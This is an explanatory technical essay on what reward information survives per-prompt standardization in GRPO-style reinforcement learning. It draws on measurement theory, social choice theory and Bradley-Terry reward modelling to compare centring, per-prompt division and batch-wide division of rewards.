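# What reward information survives per-prompt standardization in policy optimization

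## What does per-prompt standardization do to a reward?

Per-prompt standardization is a step in many methods that train language models by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's responses and makes high-scoring text more likely. The best-known method with this step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published in 2024. The training program gives the model the same prompt several times and scores each response. It then subtracts the average of those scores from each score and divides by their standard deviation. Unless all the scores were equal, the results have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so the original mean and standard deviation can't be recovered from them.

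### From a reward to an update

A prompt is the text a model receives, and a response is the text it writes back. The model gives each possible response a probability and the software draws one at random, so one prompt can lead to many different responses. A model viewed as a rule that maps prompts to response probabilities is called a *policy*. It is usually written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ given the model's adjustable parameters $\theta$. The *reward* $r$ is the number that a checker, a learned model or a rubric gives to a response. For a mathematics problem, it is often 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

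Training tries to raise the expected reward, the average over the responses that the policy would produce. The *policy gradient* is the direction in which to change $\theta$ to do that:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \big]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that most quickly makes response $y$ more probable. The method samples a response, computes this direction, and takes a step along it scaled by a number called the *advantage*. In REINFORCE, the simplest version of the method, the advantage is the reward itself.

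GRPO replaces it. For each prompt the program samples a *group* of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and computes

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In the usual setup every token (word fragment) of response $i$ gets the same $A_i$.

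A group of eight responses with rewards 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 has a mean reward of 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. If we ignore $\varepsilon$, the four correct responses get an advantage of $0.5/0.5 = +1$ and the four incorrect ones get $-1$.

If every reward is multiplied by 1,000, the mean and standard deviation both become 500, and the advantages are still +1 and −1. If 50 is added to every reward instead, the rewards become 51 and 50, the mean becomes 50.5, the standard deviation stays at 0.5, and the advantages are again +1 and −1. In general, if every reward $r_i$ becomes $a r_i + b$ with $a$ positive (a *positive affine transformation*), then $\mu$ becomes $a\mu + b$ and $\sigma$ becomes $a\sigma$. The advantages don't change, because $b$ cancels in the numerator and $a$ cancels between the numerator and denominator.

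The constant $\varepsilon$ makes this slightly inexact. *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding* (2026) uses $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, a typical value, which gives correct responses an advantage of 0.999998 in the original group and 0.999999998 in the thousandfold version. This difference has no practical effect. The effect of $\varepsilon$ becomes noticeable only when the rewards shrink to about its size. Dividing the original rewards by a million, for example, reduces the advantages to about ±0.33. Adding 50 to every reward doesn't have this effect because it leaves $\sigma$ unchanged.

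Standardization removes even more reward information when the group is very small. With two responses, the mean is the midpoint of their rewards and the standard deviation is half the gap, so the better response gets +1 and the worse one gets −1, however large the gap was. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that dividing by the standard deviation then keeps only the sign of the difference.

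### Subtracting the mean is safe

The two halves of the formula have very different standing. Subtracting a number from the reward, a *baseline*, does not change the expected update at all. If the baseline is $b$, the subtraction changes the expected update by $-b$ times the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, and that average is zero:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

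Probabilities have to add up to one, so a push of equal strength on every response cancels out on average. A baseline therefore changes the noise in the updates but not their average. With rewards of 51 and 50 and no baseline, each update pushes up whichever response was sampled, good or bad, and it takes very many samples for the pushes to cancel and leave the small difference between them.

There is a catch. The proof needs $b$ to be independent of the response under evaluation, and the group mean is not, since $r_i$ is one of the numbers in it. The way round is to compare with the *leave-one-out* baseline $b_i$, the mean of the other $G-1$ rewards, which the proof does cover. The group's total reward is $r_i + (G-1)b_i$. Dividing that by $G$ gives $\mu$, and therefore

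$$r_i - \mu = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i - b_i)$$

For a correct response in the group of eight, three of the other seven responses are correct, so $b_i = 3/7$ and $r_i - b_i = 4/7$. Multiplying by 7/8 gives 0.5, the same value as subtracting the group mean. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) both derive this equivalence. When the group size is fixed, the factor $(G-1)/G$ is the same for every response and every prompt, so centring is an unbiased method with a different step size, which a slightly higher learning rate can offset.

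### Dividing by the standard deviation is not

No similar proof shows that dividing by the standard deviation leaves the expected update unchanged. Subtracting a baseline does so because the baseline multiplies a term that averages to zero, but the division rescales the term that contains the reward.

With a large enough group, $\sigma$ practically equals the true standard deviation of the policy's rewards on that prompt. It is then a constant for the prompt, so the expected update is the correct gradient times $1/\sigma$. *SocialRL* (2026) proves this limit and shows that, after correcting for the overall scale, the error in a finite group shrinks in proportion to $1/G$. A large group therefore gives the right direction within one prompt, but $\sigma$ differs from prompt to prompt, so the sum of the updates over prompts is in general not the gradient of the average reward.

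In a group of realistic size, $\sigma$ also depends on the response being evaluated, which creates a further problem. The expected update for a prompt then follows a substitute reward, which is the response's average advantage across all the groups it might appear in. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the condition under which this substitution changes only the size of the step. The substitute must equal the true reward times a constant, plus another constant.

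Right-or-wrong rewards always meet that condition, because they take only two values and a straight line passes through any two points. Rewards with three values can violate it. Suppose the policy produces responses with rewards of 0, 1 and 10 with equal probability, and each group contains two responses. A response with reward 0 is paired with a higher-reward response two-thirds of the time and ties otherwise, so its average advantage is −2/3. The average advantage is 0 for a response with reward 1 and +2/3 for a response with reward 10. These substitute rewards are evenly spaced, so on average the step from 1 to 10 has the same weight in training as the step from 0 to 1.

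Much of the theory of GRPO, including Bay and Yearick's identity and the convergence proofs discussed below, assumes right-or-wrong rewards, so this second distortion does not appear in it.

### Three rules

Three common ways of turning rewards into advantages all subtract the group mean and differ only in the divisor. The table applies each to a batch of two prompts, each with four good and four bad responses. A good response gets a reward of 1 on prompt A and 10 on prompt B, and a bad one gets 0 on both.

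| Rule | Advantage | Prompt A | Prompt B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per-prompt standardization | $(r_i - \mu)/(\sigma + \varepsilon)$ | ±1 | ±1 |
| Centring only | $r_i - \mu$ | ±0.5 | ±5 |
| Centring with one standard deviation for the whole batch | $(r_i - \mu)/(\sigma_{\text{batch}} + \varepsilon)$ | ±0.14 | ±1.41 |

The tenfold difference between the prompts is present under the second and third rules and absent under the first.

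Implementations of the third rule differ in whether they compute the batch-wide standard deviation from the original rewards or the centred ones. SWIFT's *REINFORCE++*, a documentation page for the training library SWIFT, lists settings for both. In the example, the two divisors are about 4.2 and 3.6, and the table uses the second. All prompts in the batch share one divisor in both cases, so the ratio between prompts is the same.

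### Where the rules came from

GRPO began as a way to save memory. The established method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), uses a baseline predicted by a second network, which is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) replaced that prediction with the mean reward of a group of 64 responses to the same question. This training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. The rewards came from a learned reward model. The paper notes that group-relative scores suit such models because they are usually trained on comparisons between answers to the same question. That is a good reason to distrust the absolute level of a learned reward, but a weaker reason to distrust the level of a checker's 1 or a carefully set penalty.

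The usual argument for dividing by the standard deviation is convenience. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the division makes advantages comparable across prompts with different reward ranges. It also credits DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek's 2025 reasoning model, with showing how far GRPO could go on mathematics and code with only a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Many groups then tried to reproduce the result.

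In March 2025, Liu and colleagues objected to two divisions in the GRPO objective. One divides each response's contribution by its length, which softens the penalty on long wrong answers. The other divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always or almost never gets right. They noted that normalizing advantages was already common in reinforcement learning, but typically across a whole batch rather than per question. Their variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), removes both divisions, leaving only centring. In their main comparison, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Dr. GRPO kept wrong answers much shorter than GRPO did, with similar reasoning performance. Because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, we can learn little from this experiment about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation alone.

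*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defends the division as an adaptive step size. Where a prompt's rewards vary little, the objective curves less, so a longer step is safe. The proof assumes right-or-wrong rewards and exactly one correct answer per question. In the paper's experiments at 1.5 billion parameters, per-prompt standardization beat both no normalization and normalization over all prompts together. At 7 billion, they found no statistically significant difference between the three approaches.

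### Which rule is in use now

Ge and colleagues called GRPO the "de facto standard" in January 2026, and in August *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) described group-based objectives like it as standard for post-training. The name GRPO does not identify the divisor used in a given training run, but the defaults of the open-source training libraries are more specific.

Hugging Face's TRL library standardizes rewards per prompt by default, with eight responses per prompt, according to *GRPO Trainer*, its documentation for version 1.6.0. Users can also choose to scale rewards across the whole batch or not at all. (The library has since reached version 1.10.0.) TRL's default loss no longer divides by the length of each response, but TRL still divides by the group's standard deviation, so it has adopted half of the 2025 critique. In verl, another open-source library, users who want Dr. GRPO have to switch that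 division off, according to verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, which implies that it is otherwise on. NVIDIA's NeMo RL library has an optional cap on advantages, which is off by default. *An In-depth Walkthrough of GRPO in NeMo RL* explains that the cap exists because standardized advantages "can become very large" when a prompt's rewards hardly vary.

The AReaL library is the exception. By default, it divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, according to Zeng, Fu and colleagues in *PPO, GRPO, and Related Algorithms*, last updated on 4 January 2026. They acknowledge that Dr. GRPO recommends no division, but keep this default for backward compatibility. The configuration they list as "GRPO" also takes the mean over the whole batch, which matches none of the three rules, although the GRPO formula further down the same page uses the group's own mean and standard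 deviation. Readers therefore need to check a "GRPO" run's settings to find out what it did to its rewards.

Default settings are better evidence about ordinary users than about large laboratories, which can write their own training code. Researchers do change the defaults. For example, the experiments in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (November 2026) use unnormalized advantages for every method compared, because dividing by the standard deviation would have added its own distortion.

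## Which facts about a reward are meaningful, and which does each training rule keep?

Dividing by a group's standard deviation loses information only if the sizes of the original score differences were meaningful. If a rater's scores show only which of two responses is better, a tenfold difference in spread between two prompts reflects only how the rater wrote the scores down, and removing it does no harm. If the scores estimate money lost, dividing removes information about how much more money is at stake on one prompt than on the other. Measurement theory has a test for telling these cases apart, and economists have extended it to comparisons between people, which have the same form as comparisons between prompts.

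### Scale types

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science asked a committee whether anyone could measure human sensation. Its 19 members still disagreed in their final report in 1940, largely over what "measurement" meant. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) proposed classifying scales by how their numbers can be changed without making them less useful.

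On an *ordinal* scale, only the order of the numbers matters, so any change that preserves the order loses no information. Mineral hardness is the classic example, where the values 1, 2, 3 could be replaced with 1, 50, 51. An *interval* scale, such as temperature in Celsius, allows only positive affine transformations, such as multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32 to get Fahrenheit. A *ratio* scale, such as length, has a true zero and allows only multiplication by a positive number, as in converting inches to feet.

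A statement is meaningful only if it stays true under every change that the scale permits. "20 degrees is twice as warm as 10 degrees" is not meaningful in Celsius, because the same temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit. "The rise from 10 to 20 was twice the rise from 20 to 25" is meaningful, because the rises are 18 and 9 in Fahrenheit.

Stevens used the test to decide which statistics suit which scale. Means and standard deviations need at least an interval scale, where equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the quantity measured. He conceded that researchers often average ordinal scores and get fruitful results. GRPO also averages ordinal scores whenever its reward is a rubric grade from 1 to 5.

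### Why utility has no natural zero or unit

The best-known interval scale in economics is the utility function of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It represents the preferences of someone whose choices between lotteries obey a few consistency axioms. For any outcome $x$ between the best and the worst, there is a probability $p$ at which the person is indifferent between getting $x$ for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise. If we assign utilities of 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst, the lottery has an expected utility of $p$, so $x$ must have a utility of $p$ too.

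We chose 1 and 0 as the utilities of the best and worst outcomes. If we had chosen 50 and 30 instead, $x$ would get $30 + 20p$, and every comparison of expected utilities would come out the same way. A non-affine change can reverse a preference. If $p$ is 0.6, the person prefers $x$, with a utility of 0.6, to an even chance of the best and worst outcomes, with an expected utility of 0.5. Squaring the utilities lowers the value of $x$ to 0.36 but leaves the even chance at 0.5, so the preference reverses.

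Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility is therefore unique up to a positive affine transformation, so each person's zero and unit are arbitrary. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, a philosophy paper, gives an example. Alice's and Bob's utility functions alone don't make it meaningful to say that the utility difference between coffee and tea for Alice is twice the difference between beer and vodka for Bob.

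A policy is a lottery over responses, and training on expected reward treats the reward as a utility whose zero and unit are arbitrary. On a single prompt with a large group, standardization removes only that zero and unit, so it doesn't change which of two policies has the higher expected reward. With more than one prompt, it can change which policy ranks higher, because it divides each prompt's rewards by that prompt's own standard deviation.

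### Comparing people and comparing prompts

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences or welfare into one decision. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen set out a way to describe how much information about welfare a method of combining it may use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes three kinds of comparison:

- A *level comparison* asks whether one person is at least as well off under one alternative as another person is under some alternative.
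- A *unit comparison* gives the ratio between one person's gain from a switch and another person's gain from a switch.
- A *zero comparison* asks whether a person's welfare is above, at or below zero.

Level and unit comparisons can also be made within one person's welfare. As with Stevens, the changes to the numbers that leave the information intact determine which comparisons are meaningful. In the table, $W_i$ is the welfare of person $i$, $a$ is a positive number and $b$ is any number. A subscript on a number or function means that it may differ from person to person.

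| Class | Permitted change | Meaningful comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ONC (ordinal, non-comparable) | any increasing function $\phi_i(W_i)$ | levels within one person |
| CNC (cardinal, non-comparable) | $a_i W_i + b_i$ | levels and units within one person |
| CUC (cardinal, unit-comparable) | $a W_i + b_i$ | the same, plus units between people |
| CFC (cardinal, fully comparable) | $a W_i + b$ | levels and units, within and between people |
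| RFC (ratio scale, fully comparable) | $a W_i$ | levels, units and zero, within and between people |
| ONC+0 (ordinal with a zero) | any increasing function $\phi_i(W_i)$ with $\phi_i(0) = 0$ | levels within one person, and zero |

We can apply this to training by treating prompts as the people. The alternatives are responses when we consider one prompt and policies when we consider several, because each response belongs to only one prompt. A prompt's "welfare" under a policy is the expected reward on that prompt.

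Summing these expected rewards corresponds to classical utilitarianism, which ranks alternatives by total welfare. This ranking requires only CUC. A separate constant for each prompt adds the same amount to every policy's total, and a common multiplier scales all the totals equally, so neither can change which total is larger, but using a different multiplier for each prompt can.

The three kinds of comparison correspond to three facts we might want a policy to learn. A unit comparison between prompts captures *stakes*, which is how much the difference between a good and a bad response matters on one prompt compared with the same difference on another. A unit comparison within a prompt captures *severity*, which is the size of the loss a harmful response causes relative to other losses on that prompt. *Absolute badness* is how bad a response is on a fixed scale, and it requires a level comparison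 between prompts or a meaningful zero.

### What each rule keeps

The next table classifies the training rules in the same way. All of them preserve the order of the responses within a group.

| Rule | Changes to rewards that leave the advantages alone | Units within a prompt | Units across prompts | Levels across prompts | Class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per-prompt standardization, groups of two | any increasing function, separate for each prompt | no | no | no | ONC |
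| Per-prompt standardization, larger groups | separate multiplier and constant for each prompt | yes, inside one group | no | no | CNC |
| Centring with a batch-wide divisor | common multiplier, separate constants | yes | yes | no | CUC |
| Centring only | separate constants | yes | yes | no | CUC, plus the size of the unit |

Groups of two are in the lowest class because their standardized advantages are always +1 and −1, or both zero if the rewards tie. For larger groups, the CNC entry follows from the algebra, and *SetGRPO* (2026) confirms it numerically. Applying four positive affine transformations to the rewards of a fixed set of response groups caused no systematic change in the training coefficients.

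The "yes" for units within a prompt holds only inside a single group, where the ratios between reward differences survive because every difference has the same divisor. The ratios don't survive averaging across many groups for the same prompt, as the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 10 showed for groups of two. In groups of three, the average advantages in that example are about −0.81, −0.13 and +0.94, so the step from 1 to 10 has about 1.6 times the weight of the step from 0 to 1, when it should have nine times.

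The entry for the batch-wide divisor assumes that the divisor is computed from the centred rewards. If it were computed from the original rewards, adding a constant to one prompt's rewards would change the length of the whole step. Centring without any divisor also preserves the size of the unit. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, call this class of information translation-scale measurability. In training, a larger unit means proportionally longer steps.

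The difference between CNC and CUC matters in practice for *ViRA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to zoom into very large photographs. It uses sets of up to three versions of a photo, identical except for one small object, and asks the same question about each version, with a different correct answer each time. *ViRA* multiplies the centred rewards on each version by a weight that grows when the model answers the other versions correctly. Each version has its own group, so dividing by that group's standard deviation would cancel the weight and leave ordinary GRPO. *ViRA* therefore divides by one number for the whole batch.

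With the same data and rewards, the method got every version right in 63.3% of the test sets, compared with 59.3% for GRPO applied to each version separately. Without the weight, it reached 58.7%, so the common divisor did not help by itself. It helped when combined with the weight because it then preserved useful information about the relative importance of groups.

No rule in the table preserves levels across prompts. Training on the raw rewards wouldn't either, since adding a constant to one prompt's rewards doesn't change the expected update. Even CFC, which no rule reaches, would not preserve a reward's position relative to zero. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, notes that without a meaningful zero, full comparability of levels and units can't distinguish a society in abject poverty from one with unlimited riches, since adding the same constant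 to everybody's utility changes neither kind of comparison.

### How standardization escapes Arrow's theorem

A rule in the CNC class faces a famous obstacle. Consider a rule that ranks policies using their expected rewards on each prompt. In these terms, the economist Kenneth Arrow's conditions for a reasonable rule are:

- *Universal domain*: the rule works for any rewards.
- *Ordering*: the ranking is complete and transitive.
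- *Weak Pareto*: a policy that does better on every prompt ranks higher.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the ranking of two policies depends only on the rewards of those two.
- *Non-dictatorship*: no single prompt decides the ranking whatever happens on the others.

Arrow showed that no rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three alternatives and only ordinal, non-comparable information. Sen showed that the same is true under cardinal non-comparability (CNC).

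Cardinal information makes no difference because, as Roberts explains, independence restricts the rule to two policies at a time. If the zero and unit are arbitrary, only the order of two numbers is meaningful, since 10 and 0 are equivalent to 1 and 0 or to 1,000 and 999. A ratio of differences on one prompt needs a third policy, which independence forbids the rule from using.

One way out is to use a common unit. Under CUC, the sum of rewards satisfies all five conditions. According to Roberts, the only other rules that do are sums that weight individuals differently, and requiring the rule to treat everyone alike excludes those. Centring keeps a common unit, with or without a batch-wide divisor.

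Per-prompt standardization uses no common unit, and it makes the gap between two responses depend on the other responses in the group, because they affect the divisor. Suppose prompts A and B each have a group with rewards 1, 1, 0, 0. After standardization, the gap between a good and a bad response is 2 on both prompts. If an outstanding response replaces one of the good responses to A, so that A's rewards are 10, 1, 0, 0, A's standard deviation rises from 0.5 to about 4.2. The gap between A's responses with rewards 1 and 0 then shrinks from 2 to about 0.24, while the same gap on B stays at 2.

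This can reverse a trade-off. A small parameter change could shift probability from a response with reward 0 to the one with reward 1 on prompt A, and do the opposite at half the strength on prompt B. This is a net gain under both the original rewards and the standardized advantages from the first pair of groups, which give a gain of 2 on A and a loss of 1 on B. With the outstanding response in A's group, the gain falls to 0.24 while the loss stays at 1, so the update now goes against the change, even though the rewards of the responses whose probabilities it would alter are the same as before.

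Breaking independence isn't necessarily a fault. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) argue that it is unavoidable if comparisons between people must rest on their preferences alone. Their rule rescales each person's utility to run from 0 to 1 and then adds up the results. They prove that it is the only rule that satisfies a weakened version of Arrow's axioms. They weaken the axioms mainly by letting social preferences respond to how intense people's preferences are.

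A defender of GRPO could make the same argument, but GRPO's basis for comparison is much less stable. Relative utilitarianism measures each person's range over a given set of alternatives, while GRPO measures spread over a few responses sampled from a changing policy. The relative weight of rewards on two prompts therefore varies by chance and drifts during training.

Repeated responses also change the standardized gap between two rewards. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an essay on combining moral theories, shows that adding a copy of an existing option changes the result of normalizing by variance, but not of normalizing by the range from worst to best. Near-copies are common in a group of sampled responses. When equal numbers of responses have rewards of 1 and 0, the standardized gap is 2, but when one response has reward 1 and three have reward 0, it is 2.31.

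*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* favours variance normalization, on the grounds that it gives each theory equal influence, but recommends computing the variance across all the decisions one might face. "Narrow" methods, which compute the variance separately for each decision, can lead to choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. Per-prompt standardization is narrow because it computes a new divisor for every group.

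### Where the analogy is weak

Such a cycle would be a serious defect in a rule for making final choices between policies. Training instead computes a direction, takes a small step along it, and samples again. Arrow's theorem concerns complete rankings, so it doesn't prove that standardized training must go wrong. But the invariance argument doesn't depend on the theorem. If two reward functions produce identical advantages in every group, training on one is the same as training on the other.

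Prompts also differ from people in that no one is wronged when a trivia question counts for less than a question about drug doses. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) treats the preferences behind training as those of a single party, the developer. On that view, a common unit exists in principle, because the developer can ask how much improvement on one prompt would make up for a loss on another. The classic reason for doubting comparisons between people, that no one can look into two minds at once, doesn't apply.

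*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a stronger reason not to worry. It establishes exactly which changes to a reward leave the set of optimal policies unchanged. The proofs cover decisions with many steps, and a prompt followed by one complete response is a simple special case. In that case, the only condition is that the best responses to each prompt remain the best. Separate multipliers for separate prompts satisfy this condition, so a model that could learn the best response to every prompt would have the same optimal policies with or without them.

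Real training falls short of that ideal in two ways. First, many methods penalize the policy for moving away from the starting model, so the size of a reward difference affects how far the policy moves. Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for policies that trade reward against randomness. In the one-response case, such a policy determines each prompt's rewards up to an added constant, but multiplying those rewards changes the policy. For example, if two responses differ in reward by 1, a policy with probabilities proportional to $e^{r}$ prefers the better one by about 2.7 to 1. If they differ by 10, the ratio is about 22,000 to 1.

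The other shortfall is that all prompts share the same parameters, so improving on one can make another worse. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples during a run of Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. The overall loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. GRPO is a different method, but it also shares parameters across prompts. Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies, because practical algorithms may not find the best one. Separate multipliers for each prompt can change that ranking when policies are ranked by their average reward across prompts.

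### What scale did the reward have to begin with?

The table shows what information each rule can preserve, but the reward has to contain that information first. A right-or-wrong checker produces only one reward difference on each prompt, so there is no second difference to compare it with. It also gives every correct answer the same reward, which treats all problems as having equal stakes, usually without anyone having considered whether they do. Rubric grades are ordinal unless someone has designed the steps to be equal. A penalty that a developer sets in proportion to expected harm can be a ratio scale, and a per-prompt divisor can lose the most information in this case.

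Learned reward models are a more complicated case. Developers usually train them on comparisons in which a rater sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better. The standard way to turn these choices into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))}}$$

The formula depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes, their absolute values don't matter. If every comparison is between responses to the same prompt, we can add a different constant to each prompt's rewards without changing any predicted choice. The data thus determine reward differences within a prompt but not reward levels across prompts. The trained model's reward levels come from its architecture and training rather than from the raters' choices.

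The formula does supply a unit, which measures agreement among raters. If a share $p$ of raters prefers $y_1$, the gap is $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, so a gap of 1 corresponds to 73% agreement. When 99% of raters agree, the gap is $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$, whether the worse response contains a typo or a recipe that would poison someone. A typo so plain that 99.9% of raters reject it has a gap of 6.9, which is larger than the gap for a poisonous recipe that one rater in a hundred failed to notice. Whitfill and Slocum make the same point with a spelling error and dangerously incorrect medical advice.

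The unit also depends on raters making mistakes. If they always chose the response they valued more, every gap would produce 100% agreement and the data would reveal only the order of the responses. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of this form carry cardinal information that noiseless ones lack. They add that the result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. Actual datasets typically contain one comparison per pair of responses, as Whitfill and Slocum point out, so the share of raters who would agree has to be inferred from other pairs.

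Whitfill and Slocum tested how well these gaps track importance by asking five labelers how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, for more than 25,000 pairs. A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone. Some of that advantage may exist because the first model learned the right units. But the amounts were also more concentrated around their centre, with thinner tails, than the Bradley-Terry model implies. This is separate evidence that agreement is a poor substitute for importance.

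For rewards learned from pairwise comparisons, the case against the per-prompt divisor is weaker than it looks in the table. A batch-wide divisor would preserve the ratio between reward gaps on different prompts, but that ratio compares how strongly raters agreed on each prompt. It doesn't measure stakes or severity, because the raters only had to say which response was better.

The missing levels are easier to supply, by comparing responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory does not require both responses in a comparison to answer the same prompt. It finds that comparisons across prompts can improve annotation quality, because the rewards in such pairs tend to differ more. A rater who judges a dull poem better than a poisonous recipe links the reward scales of two prompts. With enough such links, only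 one constant, common to all prompts, remains undetermined. A reward model could then represent one prompt's best response as worse than another prompt's worst. But each of the three training rules subtracts the prompt's own mean, so the policy would still not receive this information.

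## Does it matter that absolute badness is removed?

Suppose the model writes four responses to one prompt, with rewards of −100, −100, −100 and −99. Their mean is −99.75 and their standard deviation is about 0.43, so the advantages are about −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and +1.73. Rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1 give the same advantages. If the four responses are recipes for poison and the last is slightly less effective than the others, training reinforces it as strongly as it would reinforce the only correct answer among four attempts at a maths problem.

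Something similar happens in real training runs. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (*CoRPO*, 2025) trained a model to judge which of two solutions to a problem was correct. The reward was 1 for a confident right verdict, 0.5 for a hesitant right one, −1 for a hesitant wrong one and −2 for a confident wrong one. In one group the mean reward was −1.125, so a hesitant wrong verdict had a centred advantage of +0.125. Seven rewards of −1 and one of −2 would produce that mean, and training would then reinforce the seven hesitant wrong verdicts. In one batch early in GRPO training, 18% of the responses were wrong but had positive advantages.

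### Why the level often doesn't matter

Centring the rewards removes absolute badness even without dividing by the standard deviation. It turns both groups of four into −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 and +0.75, and it leaves the direction of the expected update unchanged.

The level of the rewards also has no effect on which policy is best for a prompt. Adding 100 to every reward doesn't change which response has the highest one. The level also makes no difference when training penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model, usually with a *KL penalty*. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, give the condition that the best policy $\pi^*$ then satisfies for every response $y$:

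$$r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = V$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $V$ is a single number for the whole prompt. If we write this condition for two responses and subtract one from the other, $V$ cancels:

$$\beta \left[ \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)} - \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} \right] = r(y_1) - r(y_2)$$

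The relative probabilities of two responses therefore depend only on the difference between their rewards.

This makes sense because a policy has to give some response to every prompt. If every possible response were terrible, the least bad one would be the right choice. Usually there is an acceptable alternative, such as a refusal, and comparing the other responses with it turns their absolute badness into a difference in reward within the prompt. If a refusal with a reward of 0 replaces one of the −100 responses in the first group, the advantages become −0.59 for each remaining −100 response, −0.56 for the −99 response and +1.73 for the refusal. Training now discourages the least bad recipe almost as strongly as the other two.

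### When the group contains no acceptable response

This defence works only if the group contains a refusal. If the policy refuses 1% of the time, about 96% of groups of four contain no refusal ($0.99^4 \approx 0.96$). In those groups, a −99 response gets a positive advantage whenever it appears alongside a −100 response.

With centring alone, the rare groups that contain a refusal make up for this because their advantages are so large. For example, rewards of −100, −100, −99 and 0 give centred advantages of −25.25, −25.25, −24.25 and +74.75. Per-prompt standardization shrinks these to the same size as the advantages in any other group, so they no longer make up for the other groups. The table shows the average advantage of each kind of response over all the groups of four in which it might appear.

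| Reward | Probability | Centring only | Per-prompt standardization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −100 | 74% | −0.94 | −0.42 |
| −99 | 25% | −0.19 | +1.18 |
| 0 (refusal) | 1% | +74.06 | +1.71 |

The policy's average reward is −98.75, so a −99 response is slightly worse than average. Centring gives this response a slightly negative average advantage, while standardization gives it a strongly positive one. The refusal has the highest average advantage under both rules, so standardized training can eventually reach it. But that training first moves a lot of probability to the −99 response. Larger groups reduce this distortion.

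The observation that centring also reinforces the least bad response is therefore a good defence of centring, but only a partial defence of per-prompt standardization.

### Large steps and reused responses

The proof that a baseline is harmless concerns the average of a single update. With large steps, the level of the rewards can affect where training ends. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, trained a simple learner to choose between two options with rewards of 1 and 0. They used a baseline of −1, which has the same effect as raising the rewards to 2 and 1. Both numbers are positive, so whichever option the learner tried became more likely. At the smallest of three step sizes, 5% of 100 runs ended on the worse option, and at the larger two the figures were 14% and 22%. (The experiment used the natural policy gradient, which takes larger steps after improbable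 choices.)

This is a reason to remove the absolute reward level, since otherwise an arbitrary zero point can decide the outcome. In another of their experiments, with three options, all the runs that used the policy's average reward as the baseline moved toward the best option.

Generating text takes a lot of compute, so many training programs take several steps on each batch of responses. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, takes 16. After the first step, the responses no longer come from the current policy, so the effects of a baseline no longer cancel out on average.

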